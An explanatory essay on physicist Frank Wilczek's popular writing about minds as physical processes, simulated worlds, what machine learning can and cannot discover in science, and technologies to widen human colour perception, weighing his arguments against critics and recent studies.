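# Frank Wilczek's popular writing on mind, computation and future intelligence

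## Mind as a physical process: the columns on a field of lights and on simulated worlds

Frank Wilczek (born 1951) is an American theoretical physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics with David Gross and David Politzer for discovering asymptotic freedom, the weakening of the strong nuclear force as quarks get closer. He also writes for general readers, and a small part of that writing concerns how minds arise from matter and whether people could build them.

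Wilczek's interest in the mind predates his work in physics. In his Nobel autobiography, *Frank Wilczek*, he recalls that he "flirted with brain science" as an undergraduate but decided that its central questions were not ready for mathematics and that he lacked the patience for laboratory work. He told Panos Charitos in *Frank Wilczek in Conversation* that at Princeton he still wanted "to understand the mind at a scientific level".

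Wilczek's own list, *Publications in the Wall Street Journal (Wilczek's Universe)*, includes 81 items published in that newspaper from July 2015 to August 2023 and five columns published in the South China Morning Post since October 2024. Judging by their titles, about nine of the 81 are about minds, machines that think or copy themselves, or intelligence elsewhere. Most of the rest are about physics. His books *A Beautiful Question* (2015) and *Fundamentals* (2021) touch on the same subjects.

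Wilczek is openly a physicalist, meaning he holds that everything, minds included, is physical or fixed by what is physical. He relies throughout on emergence, the appearance in a large system of properties that its individual parts lack, as water is wet though no single molecule is. He also mostly takes for granted substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material that carries it out. Much depends on whether this assumption is justified.

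### A walk among the lights

The artist Bruce Munro installed his *Field of Light* in part of the Desert Botanical Garden in Phoenix. It had 30,000 glowing spheres, according to GayCities' event listing, *Bruce Munro*. Wilczek walked through it at night and wrote about it in his February 2016 column, "What would it be like to walk through the mind?", which the newspaper printed as "A Light Show of Thought". In *Beauty as a Compass for Truth* (2016), he described to Krista Tippett acres of lights on a desert hillside, pulsing slowly in different colours and out of step with one another. They made him wonder what it might be like "to wander inside a mind", and he suddenly thought "that this is what thought really is".

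The natural reading is that each sphere stands for a nerve cell, each pulse for the cell's firing, and the shifting pattern across the hillside for a thought. In the column Wilczek asked why people find it so hard to accept intuitively "that life and mind can emerge from matter", a line that the philosopher Kelley Ross (2021) quotes in his review *Fundamentals, Ten Keys to Reality*. Wilczek takes the emergence as given and treats the resistance to it as a failure of human imagination, which makes a picture a sensible remedy. People tend to think of matter as solid and of thought as insubstantial. The spheres on the hillside are plainly material, but the viewer's attention goes to a pattern that belongs to no single sphere and moves while every sphere stays in place.

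A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, so representing each one with a sphere would take nearly three million installations of Munro's size. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the spheres aren't connected. Each nerve cell has thousands of connections, and its firing helps make others fire, whereas a sphere in the garden has no effect on its neighbours. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) builds a thought experiment on the fact that laboratories can already record the electrical pulses of nerve cells and trigger them at will. For a similar experiment with the lights, suppose engineers recorded every pulse in a brain for one minute and played the record back on 86 billion lamps. The hillside would show exactly the right pattern, but no lamp would flash because another had flashed. It would be odd to insist that the hillside was thinking,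 so thought must involve more than the pattern a visitor sees.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined nearly the same walk in 1714 but drew the opposite conclusion. In section 17 of the *Monadology*, he imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could enter it like a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances and not to machines. Wilczek's visitor sees the same kind of thing, though Wilczek did not mention Leibniz when he described his column to Tippett.

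Leibniz infers too much, because failing to find a property among the parts is poor evidence that the whole lacks it. A visitor small enough to walk among water molecules would find nothing wet or warm, yet physicists derive both properties from how the molecules move and attract one another. The problem for Wilczek is that nobody has derived the experience of seeing red in this way. His lights make emergence easier to picture, but they don't supply that derivation. The picture is also slightly misleading, because the pattern on the hillside delights an onlooker who already has a mind, and there is no onlooker inside a skull.

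### Worlds made of data

Four years later, Wilczek took up the idea, familiar from the *Matrix* films, that powerful computers feed us the world we experience. In his January 2020 column *Are We Living in a Simulated World?*, reprinted by MIT Physics, he separates two questions that people usually treat as one. He answers "pretty surely yes" to whether a richly experienced mental world could consist of abstract data, but "pretty surely no" to whether the world that physics and cosmology describe is such a world.

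Wilczek starts with dreams to argue that minds could live in simulated worlds. People spend an hour or two a day in worlds that their own brains generate, where the objects are only patterns of electrical excitation. Virtual reality does much the same with data from outside. He adds that many experts expect engineers to one day build self-aware minds entirely from electronic circuits, and that such minds could live in programmed worlds without knowing about the physical world that houses them.

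These examples support different claims. A dream shows that the objects of experience can be data, but the dreamer is still a living brain, as is the person wearing the headset. Only an artificial mind would make the one having the experience data too, and the only support Wilczek offers for that case is what experts expect.

Wilczek had already imagined an inhabitant of a simulated world in *The Multiverse Of Perception* (2015), an essay for the American broadcaster NPR that is mostly about how different senses would shape an animal's physics. In it, a self-aware "iSuper Mario" studies the laws of his own video game and finds a vast collection of quirky, loosely connected rules that reflect the programmer's whims. Wilczek supposes Mario would think them amusing but not profoundly beautiful. He uses the contrast with our world to argue that if a world can easily fail to embody beautiful ideas,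 it is significant that ours does.

In the 2020 column, Wilczek makes a related argument about efficiency, that nobody sensible would build a simulated world out of ingredients as hard to compute as ours. Our most accurate laws assume that space and time are smooth, and it is difficult to keep a digital computation precise when it involves continuous quantities. Calculating the properties of a single proton from the basic laws takes enormous effort, and a human body contains something like 2 × 10²⁸ protons.

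In *Frank Wilczek*, a blog post on the column, Miles Kimball was delighted to find a physicist making an essentially economic argument. Kimball reasons that resources outside the simulation are probably scarce, whatever the laws there, so whoever runs it would economise. This states the assumption well and makes its weak points easy to find. Simulators trying to save resources could store the proton's mass and charge as fixed numbers and work out its quarks only when somebody builds a collider. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made roughly this reply in 2003, long before the column, when he set out the modern simulation argument. Or the simulators might not care about saving resources. Physicists in Wilczek's own field spend supercomputer time simulating protons from quarks and gluons because they want to understand protons. They do it by replacing smooth space with a fine grid, which also somewhat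 weakens the point about continuity, since a grid far finer than any collider can resolve would look smooth to us.

Wilczek's own summary of *Fundamentals* raises a further difficulty. He writes there that a short, simple computer program can express the equations for how matter behaves. Running that program for our world would take an enormous amount of computation, whereas Mario's world has a long set of rules that takes little computation to run. Which world looks more like a programmer's work depends on whether the programmer needed to save effort in writing the rules or computing power in running them, and nobody can know that.

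Wilczek also asks what the computer is made of, but reasonably sets the question aside, since a believer in the simulation can answer that it is made of whatever exists outside. He ends with the story of Samuel Johnson, who kicked a large stone to refute Bishop Berkeley's doctrine that everything is mental. The story is not an argument against simulation, because a simulated Johnson would bounce off a simulated stone. Wilczek's answer, "pretty surely no", is too strong for the reasons he gives, but they do show that nothing in known physics counts in favour of a simulation, which is enough to justify ignoring the idea.

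### The argument under both columns

The field of lights and the programmed Mario both depend on a claim about what minds are. Wilczek states it most directly in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and *Ecology of Intelligence* (2019), a talk with discussion, both for Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers.

1. The human mind emerges from matter.
2. Physicists know the laws of matter well enough for any practical engineering, and certainly for the mild temperatures and densities inside a brain.
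3. In principle, then, engineers could reproduce everything that goes on in a brain, and nothing would be missing.
4. An engineered system could therefore do anything a human being can do, and natural intelligence is a special case of artificial intelligence.

Wilczek's last phrase means that the range of minds one could engineer includes the kind that evolution produced. In 2015 he put it as "all intelligence is machine intelligence", with natural and artificial kinds differing only in how they are made. He conceded that the word "only" covered large differences, since a brain runs vast numbers of noisy analog cells at once, while most computers run much faster digital parts one step at a time.

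In arguing that mind emerges from matter, Wilczek relies on Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In 1994 Crick gave the name "astonishing hypothesis" to the claim that a mind is nothing more than the activity of nerve cells and their molecules. Wilczek quotes it in the afterword to *Fundamentals*, and he calls it the foundation of neuroscience in a passage that Bob Morris quotes in *Frank Wilczek's simple answer to three contentious questions about AI*. As evidence, he says in Big Think's *To Understand the Brain We Need to Consider Multiple Realities* that biologists once thought metabolism and heredity needed a special vital principle, but molecular explanations have since accounted for both without one. He also told Adolfo Plasencia in *'Physicists Have Always Been Philosophers'* that physicists who run delicate experiments must correct for passing trucks, stray magnetic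 fields and temperature changes, but have never had to correct for what people are thinking.

The laboratory argument is strong against minds that act directly on instruments. It doesn't count against the view that a mind acts only inside its own brain, where nobody has made such sensitive measurements, or the view that experience accompanies brain activity but has no effects. The historical argument has a different weakness, which Sam Harris points out in *The Mystery of Consciousness II*. People define life by outward signs such as eating, growing and reproducing, so explaining those signs explains life, but something that showed none of them might still be conscious. The success of molecular biology is therefore a good reason to expect explanations of memory and speech, but a much weaker reason to expect an explanation of experience.

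Wilczek's confidence in the laws themselves is easier to share, because physicists have tested them under conditions far harsher than any brain's. He did tell Plasencia that fully understanding quantum mechanics will require a model, within the theory, of something recognisable as a conscious mind, and that no such model exists. He considers the obstacle technical rather than one of principle.

In *Fundamentals*, Wilczek tries to connect particles to people. He starts with three primary properties of matter, mass, charge and spin, and admits that it takes "quite some doing" to get from there to warmth or colour. The seventh chapter, which Wikiwand lists as "Complexity Emerges", explains part of the connection. Wilczek refers back to it for the point that gravity started out far from equilibrium. This allowed matter to fall together into stars and starlight to drive chemistry and life, which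 could not have happened in a universe already at equilibrium. In *Mind Versus Matter* (2014) he had written that matter can use its surroundings to organise itself and export entropy, or disorder. He calls what is physically essential to people "dynamic complexity", and grants that scientists have no agreed definition of it. These ideas explain why the universe has room for very complicated things, but the book offers little beyond Crick's hypothesis to explain why some of them should have experiences.

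### Whether the right computation is enough

A physicalist must accept that a perfect physical duplicate of a brain would have a mind, but need not accept that a computer program that behaves like a brain would have one. Wilczek moves very quickly from the first claim to the second. When Edge's editor, John Brockman, suggested in the 2019 discussion that the idea was simply to replicate the brain, Wilczek corrected him: "Replicate its function." Copying a brain's function is different from copying everything that goes on in it, and his premises about matter support only the claim that a complete copy would have a mind. To conclude that there could be minds in silicon, he also needs substrate independence, and he gives no argument for it.

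Many people who believe that minds are physical deny that computation alone can produce one. The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), agreed that brains are machines and that they produce minds, but held that they do so through their biology. On his view, simulating a brain need not produce a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Searle imagined a man in a room who follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives excellent answers without understanding a word. The usual reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, room and rulebook. Wilczek would presumably like that reply, since no single sphere in Munro's field thinks either. The reply stops Searle's story from being a proof, but it doesn't show that the whole system understands anything.

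The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Seth thinks a brain, unlike a computer, can't be separated into a program and the machine that runs it, because what a nerve cell does is bound up with how it keeps itself and the body going. He judges conscious AI unlikely along present lines, but more plausible if engineers make systems more like brains or living things. Caroline Jones raised a similar worry with Wilczek in 2019, saying that "the meat" was a big part of the matter. He answered that the choice between flesh and plastic was negotiable. He did agree that an intelligence learns best with senses and perhaps a skin, but that point concerns learning, and Jones was asking about experience.

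The best argument for Wilczek's step is one he does not make himself. It comes from David Chalmers, a philosopher who was in the room that day. Suppose surgeons replaced a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that did exactly the same work. The person would go on talking and behaving as before, and it is hard to believe that their experience would fade without their noticing. Seth's side can answer that no chip does everything a living cell does, so the replacement could not begin. The disagreement is then about which of a cell's activities matter, and nobody yet knows how to test that.

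Wilczek has shown little interest in this dispute. When the novelist Ian McEwan asked him in 2019 about the chances of a self-conscious machine, he replied that most physicists regard consciousness as an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own, and added, "I don't think of it as a central problem." This reply is awkward, because if consciousness has no effects, nothing a machine does could show whether it is conscious, however well it performs.

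He has also been inconsistent about it. In *An E-Mail "Interview"* (2013), with the journalist Daniel Arjona, he called the emergence of mind from matter the biggest challenge facing physics. A year later he expected science to retire the "problems" of free will and consciousness as too vague. In January 2021 he told Simon Jenkins in *How to Enjoy Reality* that consciousness is "very real", that nobody should explain it away as an illusion, and that one doesn't see it anywhere in the equations. He called the task "finding myself in the equations". A few of these remarks can be reconciled if "mind" sometimes means memory and reasoning and sometimes means experience. His remarks to McEwan and Jenkins are hard to reconcile on any reading, and the later one seems the better view.

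Ross is much harsher. He objects that no logical examination of mass, charge and spin could ever yield a colour or a fragrance, and that Wilczek can trace such things to their physical origins only by erasing what they are. This is right as a description of present knowledge, and Wilczek came close to conceding it to Jenkins. It doesn't refute physicalism, because the failure may lie in human concepts rather than in matter. Ross also appeals to quantum mechanics, where he thinks an observer's mere knowledge changes the physical state. This argument is weak, because interference between a particle's possible paths disappears whenever the surroundings carry a record of the path, whether or not anyone reads it.

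The critic's complaint about free will is stronger. Wilczek describes the sense that "I" decide to raise my hand as an illusion, or at least one way of looking at things. Later in the same book he brings free will back through complementarity, Niels Bohr's idea that two descriptions of one thing can both be valid even though nobody can apply them at the same time. In quantum mechanics, as Wilczek told Big Think, this is a theorem about position and momentum. It is an analogy when the two descriptions are of a human being as a person and as a collection of particles, and Wilczek doesn't explain how both fit the same brain.

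If Searle and Seth are right, and engineers can reproduce everything people do but nothing they feel, Wilczek's central claim still holds almost unchanged, because it says only that an engineered system could do anything a human can. "All intelligence is machine intelligence" also holds if intelligence means ability. But his prediction to Jenkins that artificial intelligences "will be people" would fail in the sense that matters most. Mario would still catalogue the rules of his game and report that they were quirky, but he would feel no amusement. The "pretty surely yes" of 2020 would apply only to dreams and headsets, where a living brain has the experience. The "pretty surely no" would become firmer. If programs cannot have experiences, then people, who do have them, are not computer programs, and Wilczek would not need his argument about how much computation it takes to simulate protons.

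## Machine learning and scientific understanding: the column on big data

Wilczek believes that an engineered system could do anything a human being can, so it could one day do physics. In his September 2019 column *Big Data Doesn't Interpret Itself*, which MIT Physics reprinted, he took up the narrower question of how much scientists can learn from data alone. He was responding to the spread of machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. He thought the history of astronomy offered "perhaps a cautionary tale".

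### From Babylon to Newton

Babylonian astronomers recorded the movements of the Sun, Moon and planets for centuries and looked for cycles. One of these, the saros, lasts 223 lunar months, or a little over 18 years, after which the Sun, Moon and Earth return to nearly the same arrangement. One eclipse is therefore a good reason to expect another 18 years later. The Babylonians could advise farmers on planting and predict lunar eclipses by assuming that such cycles would continue, without needing a theory of what the Moon was.

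Some Greek astronomers instead built geometric models, with the planets as shiny points on uniformly rotating spheres. Wilczek notes that these models were at first significantly worse at prediction than the Babylonian cycles. The Greeks corrected them by adding epicycles, smaller circles whose centres move along larger ones, which reproduce the loops that Mars and other planets seem to make in the sky. By the second century AD, Ptolemy had summarized the observations in a fairly compact and useful set of circles.

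Other Greeks treated the Sun and Moon as real objects with physical properties. Wilczek's example is Aristarchus, who in the third century BC worked out how many times farther away the Sun is than the Moon. The two approaches remained separate for many centuries. Copernicus then found that Ptolemy's models became more beautiful with the Sun at the centre, which gave a physical reason for what had looked like coincidences among Ptolemy's numbers. The best known is that every planet's model includes a motion with a period of one year. Nothing in Ptolemy's scheme requires this, but it follows if the Earth circles the Sun once a year.

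Galileo's telescope showed mountains on the Moon and satellites around Jupiter, so people began to see the points of light as places. Newton's laws finally combined accurate prediction with a physical explanation. Wilczek says this took so long because the visible patterns were "cryptic, superficial signs of the deep structure beneath". He concludes that data yields understanding only when people build mathematical models, try to keep them simple and connect them to physical reality.

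He leaves out Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler, whose work best supports the case for data. In *Fundamentals* he does credit Tycho's observatory with anticipating "Big Science", in a passage that Ross quotes in his review, *Fundamentals, Ten Keys to Reality*. Kepler gave up a circular model of Mars because it missed Tycho's positions by about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width, which led him to ellipses. He found his third law, which relates a planet's year to its distance from the Sun, by trying out relations among the numbers. But Kepler also believed that the Sun pushed the planets around, so he isn't a clear example for either side.

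### Aristarchus and the half moon

Aristarchus assumed that the Moon shines by reflected sunlight. When it looks exactly half full, the line from the Moon to the Sun must then be at right angles to the line from the Moon to the Earth. The three bodies form a right-angled triangle, and an observer on Earth needs to measure only one angle, θ, between the Sun and the Moon in the sky:

distance to the Sun ÷ distance to the Moon = 1 ÷ cos θ

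Aristarchus put the angle at 87 degrees, which makes the Sun about 19 times as far away as the Moon. The true angle is about 89.85 degrees, and the true ratio is nearly 400. Close to a right angle, tiny changes in the angle have enormous effects:

| Angle between the Sun and the half moon | Ratio of the distances |
|---|---|
| 87° | 19 |
| 89° | 57 |
| 89.85° | 382 |
| 89.95° | 1,146 |

The Moon moves about half a degree an hour relative to the Sun. By Aristarchus's figure, half moon comes about six hours before the Moon is at right angles to the Sun in the sky. The real gap is about 18 minutes, and nobody can judge by eye that precisely when the edge of the shadow becomes straight. Historians doubt that he measured the angle.

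This is the best support for Wilczek's thesis in the column. The Babylonians could have kept their records for another thousand years and predicted every lunar eclipse without any reason to ask how far away the Sun was. That question makes sense only to someone who thinks of the Moon as a ball lit by the Sun.

The example also supports a warning that Wilczek doesn't give. He calls the result brilliant but never mentions the number, which was wrong by a factor of 20. The geometry was right, but it couldn't show that the measurement was poor, and both Ptolemy and Copernicus still used a ratio of around 20. Even with his bad number, Aristarchus reached an important and correct conclusion, that the Sun is much larger than the Earth. Since the Sun and Moon look the same size, he reasoned that the Sun had to be about 19 times as wide as the Moon, which made it six or seven times as wide as the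 Earth. The real figure is 109.

### Prediction without physics

The column's title could mean that data alone cannot yield predictions, that data alone cannot yield explanations, or that machines cannot build theories. Wilczek claims only that data alone cannot yield explanations. His account of the Babylonians shows that data can yield very good predictions.

Weather forecasting now shows this on a much larger scale. A conventional forecast calculates the motion of the air from the equations of physics, whereas Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from past weather. Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that the model had so far predicted that season's storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days. "Data alone" is a slight exaggeration, because meteorologists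 use conventional physics-based models to fill the gaps between observations in the records that the AI models learn from.

Astronomy is also a favorable case for simple models, because the solar system has one very heavy body and a few light ones that hardly disturb one another. The University of Toronto's *Could machine learning mean the end of understanding in science?* lists turbulence and most of biology as exceptions, where universal equations may hold but are an inefficient way to get useful predictions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly says in his 2026 conversation with James Manyika that learned models can be accurate enough and much faster than traditional ones without necessarily explaining anything.

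### A network that learned the orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits well has also found the law behind them. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million numbers that were adjusted during training. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

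The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples, but this one did badly after seeing 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a second program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. Three don't contain distance, and one of those makes the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

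A comparison Wilczek makes about science in general also fits this kind of failure. In *The Mind-Expanding Power of Complementarity*, for Scientific American, he compares usable knowledge to bars of gold, and knowledge available only "in principle" to gold atoms dissolved in the ocean. The planets' movements contain enough information to work out the forces, but the network hadn't stored it in a form it could use for a new task.

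Newton gave a formula for gravity's strength but declined to say what caused it, and Leibniz complained about that. One could object that Newton therefore didn't explain gravity either. Wilczek seems aware of the problem. According to The Occasional Informationist's *Complementary understandings* (2022), he says in *Fundamentals* that understanding is relative and that modern science keeps raising the standard for it. But Newton's formula also covers tides, comets and falling apples, which no table of planetary positions does. An essay in The Transmitter puts the difference well: "Understanding generalizes in ways that prediction alone cannot." Vafa's experiment is a fair test by that standard, because the network had to use what it had learned on a closely related problem.

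Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a similar network in *From Kepler to Newton*. They attributed part of the earlier failure to Vafa's team dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network started with no information about which bins were neighbours and never fully learned it, so it had no reliable distances for calculating a force. Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the predictions stable. Their network then learned Kepler's ellipses, but still not Newton's forces.

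What finally produced the forces was a shorter memory. When the network could look back over 100 positions, the researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. When it could see just two positions, the reverse was true. The reason is visible in the usual approximation for short time steps:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

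Two positions supply everything on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network with such a short memory has to compute something equivalent to the force, whereas one with a long memory can fit a curve to the earlier positions and extend it.

The network with the longer memory also predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse smooths out errors. Anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would have picked the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one. Similarly, the early Greek astronomers' models predicted worse than the Babylonian cycles but eventually led to much more scientific progress.

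I would not read this as a network discovering gravity unaided, and neither do its makers. They tried two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need two, and they could find the force inside the network because they knew what to look for. Every orbit in their data also circles a sun of the same mass, so the network could not learn how gravity depends on the sun's mass. These points favour Wilczek, since the data were not enough on their own and people supplied the preference for a simple model. But that preference was a general restriction on memory, with no mention of gravity, which is much less help than the column might lead one to expect.

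### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

By the time *Fundamentals* appeared in January 2021, Wilczek viewed machine learning more favorably. The rise of artificial intelligence had made him rethink "what knowledge is, and how it's acquired", according to MIT News' *Ten “keys to reality” from Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek*. The Occasional Informationist reports that the book's chapter on complementarity treats machine learning as a kind of unconscious understanding, complementary to what people can comprehend. His example is a chess program, which may play far better than any human even though nobody can turn its vast network of numbers into principles a person could follow.

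This improves on a choice between understanding and mere pattern-matching, since people also walk and recognise faces without being able to say how. Bohr's complementarity is a stronger claim, though. No theorem makes a chess program's knowledge incompatible with a grandmaster's, as one does for position and momentum, and strong players regularly study the programs' games and borrow ideas from them. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces are also compatible, because Newton derived the ellipses from the forces. Some of what machines learn may stay beyond human comprehension, but probably because there is too much of it.

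Wilczek's January 2021 column, *Seeing Wonder Through the Eyes of Science*, describes another learner who starts from raw data. He watched his baby grandson drop spoons from a high chair and check each time that they had reached the floor. Babies somehow turn a jumble of light on a flat retina into a world of solid objects. They can also interfere with the world and see what happens, which neither the Babylonians nor Vafa's network could do. This suggests adding to the big data column's recipe that a learner who can experiment needs less help from theory than one who can only watch.

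### Whether machines can build theories

Wilczek returned to artificial intelligence in the South China Morning Post. His list of publications gives two titles, "From physics to mind: where AI really came from" (30 October 2024) and "A Beautiful, Artificial Mind" (31 October). Three weeks earlier, John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton had won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

Complexity Digest's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) describes Hopfield's invention as a network that saves and recreates patterns, with nodes that one can picture as pixels. Each node is either +1 or −1. To store a picture, the network strengthens the connections between nodes that have the same value and weakens the others. When the network is given a damaged copy, each node in turn adds up the signals from the rest and takes the sign of the total. Hopfield borrowed a formula for energy from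 the physics of magnets and showed that no such step can raise the energy. It therefore falls until the network settles, usually on the stored picture most like the damaged one. The network completes patterns with no account of what they show, much as the Babylonians did, but Hopfield's explanation of why it works is the sort of simple physical model that Wilczek recommends.

Wilczek plainly doesn't think that only people can build such models, and nothing in the 2019 column implies it. He told Charitos that he works with ChatGPT every day and that it has changed his life. He complained that it doesn't notice its own mistakes or surprise him with questions, but he considers neither limit fundamental. The milestone he is waiting for is an AI that invents chess instead of just playing it.

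The mathematics of late 2026 goes a long way towards that. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof that the work of multiplying large square tables of numbers with n rows grows as n to the power 2.25, and that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the power to be 2, so the system can't have got its answer by repeating expert opinion. Even Philip Ball, who writes of a "hair-raising fever dream of techno-utopianism" around AI, called his essay *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (2026).

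These proofs show that machines can do more than continue patterns, but they don't test Wilczek's claim about data. A proof starts from definitions and axioms, so people have already done the interpreting, and here they had also been asking the question for decades. Finding a new law of nature requires deciding what to measure and which quantities matter. Liu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that getting simple laws out of a general-purpose network without human guidance was still an unsolved problem.

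It is hard to test whether the most capable systems could discover Newton's law of gravitation, because their training data already includes it. Given Vafa's planetary positions and a computer, a current AI agent would probably try an inverse-square force within minutes. To find out whether it could have thought of the idea without that training, someone would have to train a comparable system on nothing written after 1600 and give it Tycho's observations of Mars.

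## Widening the human senses: A Beautiful Question and the perception columns

Wilczek would like devices to help people in everyday life sense what their eyes and ears miss, as the telescope did for astronomers. He calls this expanded perception. His first piece for the Wall Street Journal was a diary of one week in July 2015, and MIT News quotes him as spending most of a day "on my recent obsession: expanding perception". *A Beautiful Question*, which came out the same month, has a chapter called "The Doors of Perception", and the eighth chapter of his later book *Fundamentals* is called "There's Plenty More to See".

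### Three numbers for a whole spectrum

The light from an object usually mixes many wavelengths in different amounts, and the full list of amounts is its spectrum. The human eye doesn't record that list. It has three kinds of cone cell, the receptors for colour, and each kind produces a single number:

c_i = ∫ I(λ) S_i(λ) dλ

Here λ is the wavelength, I(λ) is the amount of light arriving at that wavelength, and S_i(λ) is how sensitive cones of kind i are to it. Multiplying the two at every wavelength and summing gives c_i, the total response. A cone's response contains no other information about the light because, as *Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals* explains, every photon a receptor absorbs has the same effect on it regardless of wavelength. A little light at a wavelength the cone absorbs well can therefore produce the same response as a lot of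 light at one it absorbs badly.

Wilczek explained the loss to Big Think by comparing colours with musical notes. Anyone who hears a C and a G together can pick out both. But a mixture of pure red and pure green light looks exactly like the pure yellow in a rainbow, as if C and G together sounded like the single note E. He attributes the difference to speed, because ears and nerves can follow the vibrations of sound but nothing in the body can follow those of light. Speed is only part of the reason, since the ear also sorts notes by place, with different parts of the inner ear responding to different frequencies. An eye with many narrowly tuned receptors could sort light similarly, but it would need the whole set at every point of the image.

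In a small example of how colours get lost, the spectrum has five bands and the eye has three receptors. The first receptor adds up the light in bands 1 and 2, the second adds up bands 2, 3 and 4, and the third adds up bands 4 and 5.

| Light | Amounts in bands 1 to 5 | Three receptors | Extra receptor for band 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 6, 4 | 2 |
| B | 1, 3, 1, 2, 2 | 4, 6, 4 | 1 |
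| C | 1, 3, 2, 1, 3 | 4, 6, 4 | 2 |

Lights A and B have different spectra, but this eye sees them as the same colour. B has one unit less than A in each of bands 1 and 3, and one unit more in band 2. The first two receptors therefore each lose one unit and gain one, so all three receptors respond to B as they did to A.

The extra receptor makes it possible to distinguish A from B, but not A from C. Determining five unknown amounts takes five independent measurements, and a real spectrum has far more than five unknown amounts.

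### An animal with twelve receptors

Mantis shrimps, marine crustaceans with 12 kinds of colour receptor, are worse than humans at telling similar colours apart, although by this reasoning they should be superb at it. The list of columns on Frank Wilczek's website includes "How the world looks to a mantis shrimp" (22 July 2016). Two years earlier, Hanne Thoen, Justin Marshall and colleagues had published a test in which they trained shrimps to recognise 10 colours and then offered each colour alongside others. According to The Scientist's *Shrimp sight*, the animals failed when the two wavelengths were less than 25 nanometres apart. Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, give the limit as 15 to 25 nanometres, compared with 1 to 8 for humans. Goldfish and honeybees also do better than the shrimps, with far fewer kinds of receptor.

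The explanation probably lies in how the receptors' signals are processed. Human nerve cells compare the signals from different cones, so a slight change in wavelength shows up as a change in the balance between them. Thoen's team proposed that mantis shrimps instead identify colours by which types of receptor respond most strongly, which would be efficient but coarse.

Wang and Marshall found that barcode reading can't fully explain how shrimps recognise colours. They taught shrimps to pick a coloured cable tie over two grey ones, then covered the tanks with coloured filters. Under green light, a grey tie and a green one excite much the same receptors, so barcode reading alone should fail. Shrimps trained on green still chose correctly in 76 per cent of 107 trials, and those trained on red did so in 74 per cent of 99 trials under red light. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Under blue light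 the score was 40 per cent, no better than chance. Only 20 of the 69 animals performed reliably enough to count, but the result suggests that shrimps also compare signals.

Thoen's result is a warning to anyone who wants to widen human vision, because an extra receptor is useless unless the brain uses its signals. But it doesn't show that the shrimps' receptors are wasted, since an animal could be bad at telling two nearly pure wavelengths apart and still be good at telling apart mixtures like A and B. *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* nevertheless casts doubt on whether mantis shrimps use all the colour distinctions their receptors allow, because no known task in nature requires so many.

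### An extra channel through ordinary eyes

Wilczek said at Edge in 2019 that an engineer who wants a machine to see ultraviolet can simply plug in an ultraviolet camera. For people, he suggests sending the extra information through the senses they already have. *Doors of Perception*, on his website, describes these senses as having "ample excess bandwidth", which evolved to handle emergencies and could be put to other uses by technology.

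Suppose a camera measures band 3 and a headset makes each part of the picture flicker at a rate that depends on the measurement. Light A would then flicker twice as fast as light B, although their colours still matched. A pattern of stripes could carry the same information. The eye still gets only three numbers from each point at each moment, so adding a fourth uses up some of the eye's resolution in time or space. The wearer would find it harder to notice real flicker or stripes, which might be acceptable when sorting minerals but not when crossing a busy road.

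Wilczek developed a one-week workshop on these ideas with Clubes de Ciencia, which runs science courses for students in Latin America. Volunteers have taught it more than a dozen times in several cities. He also taught a course at Arizona State University each spring from 2018 to 2020, with at most 20 students a year. The students learned some theory of colour perception in people and animals, then wrote programs in Python and built hardware around Arduino boards, which are small, cheap programmable circuits. Some projects added information to images from narrow slices of the spectrum or from outside the visible range. Others explored colour blindness and tetrachromacy, which is colour vision with four kinds of cone.

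Another project concerned synaesthesia, a condition in which one sense triggers another, so that a person may see colours when hearing music. *Museum of Science Project* (2019), on Wilczek's website, describes a performance system that he and the materials scientist Nathan Newman developed with the composer Mary Bichner, who has synaesthesia. As musicians played her music, LED lights displayed the colours she associates with it, and the musicians' costumes lit up in response to the sound. The description goes too far in claiming that the system let an audience "hear" colour just as synaesthesia would. The audience learned which colours Bichner sees, but they saw them with their eyes, as they would any stage lighting.

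### New signals and new colours

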